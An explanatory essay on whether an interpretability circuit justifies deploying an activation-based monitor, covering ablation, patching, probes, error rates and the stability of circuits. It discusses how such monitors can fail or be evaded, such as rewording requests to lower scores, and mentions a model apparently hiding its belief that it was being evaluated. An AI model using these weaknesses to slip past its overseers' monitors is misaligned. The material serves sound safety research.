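# When finding a compact circuit justifies deploying a monitor built on it

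## What circuits and monitors are, and what links them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Part of this work is finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal components, with the connections between them, that causes a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a user's false claim. A monitor is a detector that runs alongside a model in use. It computes a score and triggers an action when the score exceeds a threshold. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals.

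Once someone has found a circuit for a harmful behaviour, the obvious next step is to build a monitor that reads the circuit's components while the model serves users and raises an alarm when they become active. Whether the circuit justifies deploying that monitor depends on several separate claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how language models compute.

### Inside a transformer

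Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. Researchers call the vector at a given token position the residual stream, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the model's running state for that token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible next token.

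Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the residual stream of the current token. A multi-layer perceptron block, or MLP block, works on one position at a time. It computes

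MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function. The entries of the long vector in the middle of this calculation, after σ, are the neurons.

Both kinds of component add their output to what is already there. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

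h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn(h) is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads. Follow this through the whole stack and the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that any component added along the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, accordingly treat the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it.

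The additive structure lets a researcher remove or replace one component's contribution and run the rest of the model as usual. The activation of a component or layer is the set of numbers it produces on a given input. It can be the output of one head or MLP block, or the whole residual stream at some layer.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's computation as a graph, where the nodes are components (or finer units inside them) and the edges are the flow of information between them. It defines a circuit as a part of that graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to some behaviour.

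*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example of a circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper traces this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The connections are as much a part of the circuit as the heads, since the copying heads pick the right name only because of what the earlier heads have written into the residual stream.

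Researchers establish such claims by interfering with the model. One method, ablation, removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crudest form sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average as a constant offset. So to ablate a head that copies "Mary", Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name belongs in this place, but not which name. If the head matters, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" should shrink. In the intact model the gap averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

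Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation, such as the output of a single MLP block, with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every MLP block shows which blocks carry this information. The choice of the other prompt determines what kind of information the method locates. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would locate information about the prompt's language, and might show nothing about landmarks.

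Three properties summarise what these experiments can establish, and Barez and colleagues give a formula for each. To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests.

- Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates the circuit. If the model then refuses only 18 requests, necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8.
- Sufficiency is the share that survives when the researcher ablates everything else. If the circuit alone still yields 63 refusals, sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7.
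- Specificity compares the damage to the behaviour with the damage to others. Refusals fell by 72 percentage points. If two unrelated abilities fell by 9 points each, specificity is 72/(72 + 9 + 9) = 0.8.

A high value on one of these does not guarantee a high value on another, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress for necessity and sufficiency.

### From a probe to a monitor

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

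score = w·x + b

Here x is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight and adds up the results. With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. To find w and b, the researcher collects labelled examples (honest and deceptive answers, for instance), records the model's activations on them, and adjusts w and b until the examples that show the behaviour score high and the rest score low. A text has one activation per token, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining the token scores, the simplest being to average them.

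Adding a threshold to a score turns it into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the example above counts as a detection. Adding an action turns the decision into a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, where a score above the threshold can trigger a protective measure in place of the normal reply. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, its main language model.

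Actions differ a good deal in how drastic they are. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can abort a reply while the model is producing it, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, mentions automated safeguards and human review. Another possible action is to call a second monitor that uses more compute. In a cascade, a probe that uses little compute handles the cases where its score is clearly high or low and passes the uncertain ones to the second monitor, which could be another language model that examines the text.

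A probe does not require a circuit. The activation x can be the entire residual stream at some layer, and training will find whatever pattern separates the two sets of labels, whether or not the model uses that pattern. Sharkey and colleagues describe this limitation by saying that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. For a circuit, ablation and patching have shown that the components help to cause the behaviour, so a monitor that takes x from those components, or simply measures how active they are, would seem better justified than one that has only learned a correlation.

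### Measuring a monitor's errors

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of real cases it misses. A monitor that flags 50 of 1,000 harmless conversations and misses 20 of 100 real cases has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false positive rate or leaves it unchanged, and raises the false negative rate or leaves it unchanged, so either rate means little without the other.

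Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two real cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the real case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a real and a harmless case. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not give the error rates at the threshold a deployed monitor will use.

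### Why developers want to read activations

One advantage of probes is that they cost less than the usual alternative, which is to have a second language model read every conversation. According to Kramár and colleagues, that could double the cost of serving a model if the second is about as capable as the first. A probe needs only activations that the model has already computed in producing its reply, so it adds little computation beyond the sum in the formula above. That makes it feasible to check all traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system, with a model-based reviewer as the next layer.

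The other attraction is that activations may reveal what the text does not. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a worry at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method of translating activations into ordinary language. It pointed to cases where Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. However, how much activations add to a careful reading of the transcript is disputed. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

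### The inference in seven premises

The argument from "this circuit causes the behaviour" to "a monitor built on this circuit is fit to deploy" needs all of the following.

1. The circuit is real. These components do cause the behaviour, and the result is not an accident of the method or of a handful of prompts.
2. The circuit is specific to the behaviour. Ablating it does much more damage to that behaviour than to unrelated ones.
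3. The circuit's activity can be read as a signal of the behaviour. A score that someone computes from its activations is high when the behaviour occurs and low when it does not.
4. All this holds in the deployed checkpoint. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, and the version that users meet may differ from the one that researchers took apart.
5. It holds on real traffic, with its long conversations, odd formats and unexpected topics, and not only on the examples that went into building the monitor.
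6. It holds when someone tries to defeat it, for instance by rewording a harmful request until the score drops.
7. The errors are tolerable at the real base rate, meaning how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

The first two premises do not guarantee the third, because a component that causes a behaviour may not reliably indicate it. Two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show this. In the first, the behaviour occurs only when components A and B are both active. Ablating A abolishes the behaviour, so A is necessary, but a monitor that reads only A will raise a false alarm whenever A is active without B. In the second, either component is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching A into a run that lacks the behaviour produces it, so A is sufficient, but a monitor that reads only A will miss every case in which B alone is active.

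Circuit experiments mainly address the first two premises. Ablation and patching measure how a model's output changes when a researcher alters its internals, whereas a monitor has to infer the behaviour from internals it doesn't alter. Researchers also run these experiments on one version of the model and on prompts they chose, usually with nobody trying to evade detection. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results don't establish anything about behaviour outside the prompts tested. Even if repeated ablations put the first two premises beyond doubt, a researcher would therefore still have no estimate of the monitor's false positive rate.

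The remaining premises need evidence of their own. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the seven premises, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 48% sure that they all hold.

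## Checking that the circuit is real and specific to the behaviour

Wang and colleagues traced their 26 heads in GPT-2 small by hand. Researchers now mostly use automated methods, because patching every component separately takes at least one run of the model per component. The faster methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each activation. They then keep the highest-scoring components, perhaps the top 10%. Because some components will always rank in the top 10%, these methods return a circuit even if the model has no compact mechanism for the behaviour. Finding a circuit is therefore weak evidence of such a mechanism until the circuit passes tests that an arbitrary set of components would fail.

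### Necessity against a random control

Suppose a researcher has found ten attention heads that seem to make a model agree with users' false claims. The intact model agrees with 80% of such claims in a test set, and ablating the ten heads reduces this to 40%. Removing parts of a network tends to harm whatever the network does, so the researcher instead ablates ten other heads chosen at random to check whether general damage could explain the drop. Agreement falls by only 5 points, to 75%.

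Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this control into their definition of necessity:

necessity = (A_control − A_circuit) / A_intact

Here A_intact is the whole model's accuracy, A_circuit is its accuracy with the circuit ablated, and A_control is its accuracy with a random control set ablated. If we use the rate of agreement instead of accuracy, the ten heads score (75 − 40)/80, or about 0.44. The control set comes from outside the circuit and has the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks as the circuit, because losing a whole MLP block is usually worse than losing one head.

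Li and Subramani applied this to five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice task about colours named in the prompt, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity on every task except Boolean logic, where ablating the circuit reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating the control did.

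When a circuit's ablation is compared with the ablation of random sets of model components, the result depends on where the random sets come from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) examined four circuits previously discovered in transformers, including the one for Mary and John. Ablating the published circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases when they drew the random sets from the rest of the model. It did not always do more damage when they drew sets of the same size from the whole model, which could include parts of the circuit. For the two circuits in GPT-2 small, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations, an anomaly that disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from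 removing a circuit is not enough evidence to judge the circuit.

### Sufficiency, and how generous the test is

A circuit can be necessary because it supplies something that the real mechanism, located elsewhere, depends on. Sufficiency tests address this possibility, either by ablating everything outside the circuit or by transplanting the circuit's activations from one prompt into another. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use transplants to study how a model chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They define

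sufficiency = (G_singular − G_patched) / (G_singular − G_plural)

where G is the model's preference for "is" over "are", measured as a difference in log probability. G_patched is that preference on the singular sentence when the circuit's activations come from the plural one. If G is 3.5 on the singular sentence and −3.5 on the plural one, and patching brings it to −2.1, sufficiency is 5.6/7 = 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that swapping the circuit's activations has the same effect as swapping the noun.

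The test that ablates everything outside the circuit can be much too lenient. It typically keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, including many that the discovery method rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested small core circuits in five models, both with all of these connections and with only the circuit's own. Keeping them all raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. Someone who reports a circuit as just a list of heads can run only the lenient test, and should claim correspondingly less.

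Tests of sufficiency need a random control too, and their results can depend on how many components are kept for the search. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small set of components determines which programming language a code model writes. They ranked components by the effect of ablating them, kept the top k, and searched among those for a smaller set that would move the model towards Rust, C# or PHP when transplanted into a Python prompt. A circuit passed if it moved the model further in the right direction than 30 random sets of the same size did. A circuit passed in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language with k = 12, and in 6 of 15 with k = 40.

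Only one combination, CodeLlama-7B with Rust, passed both times, and there the circuit moved the preference by 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1. So a circuit can beat random sets and still have a trivial effect. Kumar and colleagues also found statistically significant effects in the wrong direction, but only when the search had failed to find a compact subset and returned all the candidates. A report of a circuit should therefore give the size and direction of the effect and the number of components the search could keep.

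The choice of prompts mattered even more. Kumar and colleagues built prompts where the next token had to be specific to one language. On these, the models' scores on a Python prompt and on its counterpart in another language differed by about 1.6, out of a possible 2. On naturally occurring code the difference was about 0.01, because at most points in real code the next token doesn't have to be specific to one language. None of the circuits from natural code passed the test. This is worrying for a monitor, since real traffic looks more like the natural code.

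Tests of outputs also cannot show that a circuit reaches those outputs by the same steps as the original network. Some methods build circuits from the units of a substitute network trained to imitate parts of the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines one such method on a toy model whose true mechanism is known. The substitute could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. A monitor meant to detect one of the intermediate steps would have nothing to read in such a circuit.

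### Minimality

Unneeded components add noise to a monitor's score, so it helps to know how much of a circuit can be removed. Shi and colleagues compared the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one they had added at random, which presumably did nothing. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit without making it a worse match for the model. They could also remove about half of the connections in the other GPT-2 circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

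"Minimal" has several meanings, and the differences matter for monitoring. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate them with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with XOR. Everything except x₂ cancels, so the output is always x₂.

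The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} computes the right output, and removing any one member breaks it. It is still not minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. The circuit {v₂, v₄} passes the stricter check that no smaller part of it works alone, but it is twice the size of {v₁}.

Suppose someone builds a monitor on {v₂, v₄} to detect when the output is 1, and that the two input bits are independent coin flips. The component v₂ equals x₁, which carries no information about x₂. Nor does v₄ by itself, since it matches the output only half the time. A linear probe that reads both components does no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever its weights, even though the circuit is sufficient and has no redundant part. A monitor on v₁ would be perfect. Real circuits are rarely this extreme, but no test of necessity, sufficiency or minimality would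 reveal the problem.

### Consistency across inputs

A circuit derived from a thousand examples is a kind of average, and the model may not use it on a particular example. A monitor built on that circuit will miss inputs where the model produces the behaviour through other components.

Li and Subramani measure this by extracting a separate circuit Cᵢ for each example i, consisting of the 10% of components with the highest scores on that example. The task's circuit S contains the components that appear in at least half of these. Then

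reuse = the average over all examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the share of each example's own circuit that the task's circuit covers. They used two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both of which estimate patching effects from quantities that they propagate backwards through the network. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. This is fairly reassuring, though the components that turned up in every single example covered only 38.5% of a circuit on average with EAP-IG.

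They then repeated the analysis with individual neurons as the units. Median reuse fell to 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. Since the models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, this still leaves roughly a thousand that recur in at least half of the examples, and ablating them hurt performance considerably on most tasks. But most of the neurons the method picks out on any one example are peculiar to that example.

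Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal for subject-verb agreement in a model with a billion parameters. They identified this circuit using sentences like the one about the cabinet, and it also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on text from Wikipedia. But subject-verb agreement is an unusually narrow and rule-governed behaviour, so it would be rash to assume that a circuit for flattery or deception would be as small or generalise as well.

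Some of the variation comes from the model itself rather than from errors in the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) computed the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradient approximation. Across inputs of the same type, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With a common approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

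### Specificity across tasks

Everything so far is compatible with a circuit that the model needs for nearly everything it does. To test for this, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. For a task A they define

specificity gap = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

where D(A, B) is the number of percentage points that accuracy on A loses when the researcher ablates the circuit for B. A gap near zero means that, for task A, removing its own circuit is no worse than removing somebody else's.

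| Units of the circuit | Method | Median reuse across inputs | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across inputs but barely distinguish one task from another. The neuron circuits distinguish tasks well, except in the Mary-and-John task, where the neuron circuit could be removed without any loss of accuracy. In one model, Li and Subramani also tried the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of many candidate concepts. Much like neurons, these features were specific to the task but inconsistent from one example to the next.

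Shared MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, so it is unlikely to have much to do with any task. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Each of these models has only 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components is about 23, so the circuits for different tasks almost inevitably share most of these blocks.

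Li and Subramani tried to fix this in the circuits of heads and MLP blocks by keeping only the components exclusive to one task. For every task except addition, ablating those components hurt the other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

This study tested ordinary abilities, and nobody knows whether circuits for refusing or deceiving overlap as much. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that work with directions in activation space, as many probes do. Still, a circuit reported as a list of heads and MLP blocks should count as unspecific until tests on other tasks show otherwise.

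In the earlier example, removing ten heads cut agreement with false claims by 40 points, against 5 for the random control. The researcher now ablates the same heads while the model answers questions about a document that the user has pasted in, and accuracy falls by 38 points. On the formula from Barez and colleagues, specificity is 40/(40 + 38) = 0.51, where 0.5 means equal damage to both behaviours. Agreement with false claims does depend on these heads, but they may carry the content of the user's message to the place where the reply begins, which the model needs equally for agreeing with a claim and for answering a question about a document.

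A monitor that measures only how active the ten heads are will then respond both when the model agrees with a false claim and when it answers questions about a document. Suppose its scores average 5.0 for agreement with a false claim, 4.8 for document questions and 1.0 for small talk, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. With a threshold of 3.5, the monitor catches 93% of the cases of agreement with a false claim and flags only 0.6% of the small talk, but it also flags 90% of the harmless conversations about documents. Its AUROC would be 0.998 if small talk were the only harmless comparison, but it is 0.56 against the document questions, barely above chance.

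The 38-point loss doesn't prove that the monitor will fire on documents. Ablation shows that the model depends on the heads for both tasks, but the heads might pass on different information in each. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites earlier findings that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input. If that is true of these heads, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation might distinguish them, even though a plain measure of activity can't. Either way, the monitor's test set should include harmless examples from every task that suffers when the circuit is removed.

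### Stability across methods and samples

If the ten heads are the mechanism, rerunning the search with another discovery method or a different sample of prompts should find roughly the same heads. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten heads with six in common score 6/14, or 0.43.

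Li and Subramani found that the circuits EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task, in the same model, had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG produced for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, which makes it doubtful that the method is identifying a fact about the task.

To measure the effect of sampling, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets for each of three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a small Llama model, sampling from the original examples with replacement. The circuits from these datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 with one another, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80. Changing the settings of the discovery method could change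 them far more, and some settings produced circuits that overlapped with a typical circuit for the same task by only 0.07 to 0.09. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches an index of at least 0.8 under at least 100 such resamplings.

These figures may overstate the problem, because many of the circuits were poor, and there is no particular reason to expect two failed searches to find similar circuits. The resampled circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. The value of 0.07 comes from circuits with fewer than ten connections that disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs.

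Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can differ greatly in their parts and still be the same mechanism. They tested models on copying a token from an earlier repetition, so that given A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four bands, based on how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They then extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

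The connections unique to one condition were not usefully specialised for it, although the circuits' structure suggested that each was partly specialised for rare or common tokens. Adding these connections to the core that all conditions shared raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions from the same condition, yet each circuit did about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

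Makou and colleagues checked whether these tests can detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. They confirmed by ablation that six of the transformers used different components for each rule, and the tests detected this difference. However, the main result comes from a very simple copying task, with a smaller replication on verb agreement, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

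So low overlap doesn't prove that a circuit is spurious. This strengthens the case for the first premise more than the case for the monitor, because a monitor has to read particular components, and two circuits that do the same job may not be equally readable, as {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} show in the toy network. The work of Makou and colleagues does offer a sensible way to choose. Connections shared by all five conditions recurred in all three extractions 57% to 82% of the time, whereas those found in only one condition did so 1% to 2% of the time. Extracting the circuit several times and keeping what recurs in most runs should remove most of the accidental parts, but it doesn't help establish that the circuit is specific to the behaviour.

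### How good the evidence can get

Some circuits do much better on these tests than the ones above. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and is less able to mix several functions. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Ablating everything outside a circuit left task performance intact, while ablating the circuit itself severely damaged performance. The circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

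Another of their circuits determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict two mistakes. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with only one. The full model made both mistakes. Successful predictions like these are better evidence than an ablation score because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. They would also be useful for a monitor because they show in advance which inputs will fool it.

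Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They also call mean ablation an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations.

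An ordinary test compares a circuit with its model on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use software for verifying neural networks, which can prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of a given image. The circuits they certified had this property in 100% of cases. Circuits found by the same search procedure with ordinary sampling were nearly as large but had it in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Agreement on sampled inputs therefore did not reliably predict agreement on nearby inputs.

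So far the method works only on small image classifiers, and current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. On one standard set of photographs, the method took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. The proof also covers only the circuit's agreement with the model near the chosen inputs, not other tasks, so a certified circuit could fail the specificity test as the ten heads do.

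## Choosing what the monitor reads, and whether the circuit helps

Even if the ten heads had passed the specificity test, anyone building a monitor on them would still have to decide which numbers go into its score. There are five main options, and most don't require a circuit.

- The outputs of the circuit's own heads. In many current models a head produces 128 numbers, so ten heads give a probe 1,280 inputs, all from components with a demonstrated causal role. A variant looks at where the heads attend instead of what they output.
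- One direction in the residual stream. The monitor computes w·x for a fixed w, such as the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. This costs almost nothing, and a researcher can test the direction causally by removing it from the activations.
- A probe on a whole layer. The formula is the same, but training can choose whatever weights best separate the labels. The probe has access to everything that any component has written so far, including components that the circuit search missed.
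- Sparse features. These are the candidate concepts of a sparse autoencoder, only a few of which are active at once. If the monitor uses a handful of them, a person can look up what each one responds to.
- The structure of a traced computation. The researcher works out which units influenced which others on a particular input, and trains a classifier on properties of the resulting graph. This might reveal a faulty computation even when no single activation looks unusual, but tracing every input is expensive.

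The additive structure of the residual stream shows how reading the heads differs from probing a whole layer. Let o₁ to o₁₀ be the vectors that the ten heads add, and let r be everything else in the residual stream at some later layer. Then x = o₁ + … + o₁₀ + r, and the two scores (leaving out the constant b) are

layer probe: w·x = w·o₁ + … + w·o₁₀ + w·r

head probe: w₁·o₁ + … + w₁₀·o₁₀

The head probe can weight each head differently and ignores r. The layer probe has to apply the same weights to all ten heads, so if two heads write opposite vectors, the vectors cancel and the probe detects neither. But r may contain evidence of the behaviour that didn't come from these heads, and the head probe will miss it.

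### Causing a behaviour and signalling it

Causal tests measure how much the behaviour changes when a component's activation changes, but a monitor depends on how much the activation already differs between real cases and harmless ones. Either difference can be large when the other is zero.

Suppose a component's output averages 10.0 when the model agrees with a false claim and 9.9 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The model relies on this output, so setting it to zero, a change of about ten units, may make agreement fall sharply. But as a detector of agreement, the component has an AUROC of only 0.53 (assuming normal distributions). Suppose a second component has the same standard deviation and averages 3 when the model agrees and 0 otherwise, but no later component uses its output. Its AUROC is 0.98, even though setting that output to zero doesn't affect the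 model's behavior.

The weak detector seems less puzzling if the researcher replaces the component's output with its average instead of with zero, because the average keeps the constant part that the model relies on. But average ablation doesn't solve the problem in general, because a component's output can vary a lot and matter a lot while varying with something other than the behaviour. Heads that carry the content of the user's message are an example.

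Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found this gap in a real model. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks for which earlier research had proposed what intermediate variables the model computes. To test whether a representation carries such a variable, they transplanted it from one input into another and counted how often the output changed as the proposed algorithm predicts. Representations that did well on this test were generally also good predictors of whether the model's answer would be correct. However, some in the earlier layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it then gets the answer right.

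Researchers had already found something similar in model editing, which tries to change a fact that a model has stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reported that causal evidence about which layer stores a fact was almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit.

Conversely, a model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained linear probes on DeepSeek-14B's activations while the model reread its own written analysis of possibly vulnerable code. The probes detected whether the analysis included steps such as identifying a vulnerability, with average AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But the analysis was part of the input, and classifiers given only its text did about as well, so the probes may have detected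 little more than its wording.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues ablated the direction one probe had found. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051). The result suggests that the model used the information, but it is much less clear than the probe scores might lead one to expect.

### Control probes

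A linear probe on the residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights and a constant, so it can almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. Datasets for training monitors are often smaller than this, and a perfect score on the training data is then meaningless.

Label-shuffled control probes help to tell learning from memorising. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, trains a probe by exactly the same procedure, and scores it on held-out examples. Since nothing real is left to learn, its AUROC should be around 0.5. The quantity of interest is

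selectivity = score with real labels − score with shuffled labels

If the control scores well above 0.5, something is wrong with the procedure. One common cause is trying many layers and reporting the best. With 50 real cases and 50 harmless ones, a worthless score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 40 independent worthless scores will average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the true inflation is smaller. The easiest way to measure it is to run the whole search on shuffled labels.

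Another cause is repetition in the data. Suppose a dataset has 40 scenarios with 25 paraphrases each, and all paraphrases of a scenario share a label. If the researcher splits the examples at random, nearly every scenario will appear in both the training and test sets. Giving each *scenario* a random label will expose this problem, but shuffling individual labels won't. A probe that scores 0.95 with the real labels and 0.90 with random scenario labels could have got most of its score by recognising scenarios. The researcher can prevent this by holding out entire scenarios for the test set.

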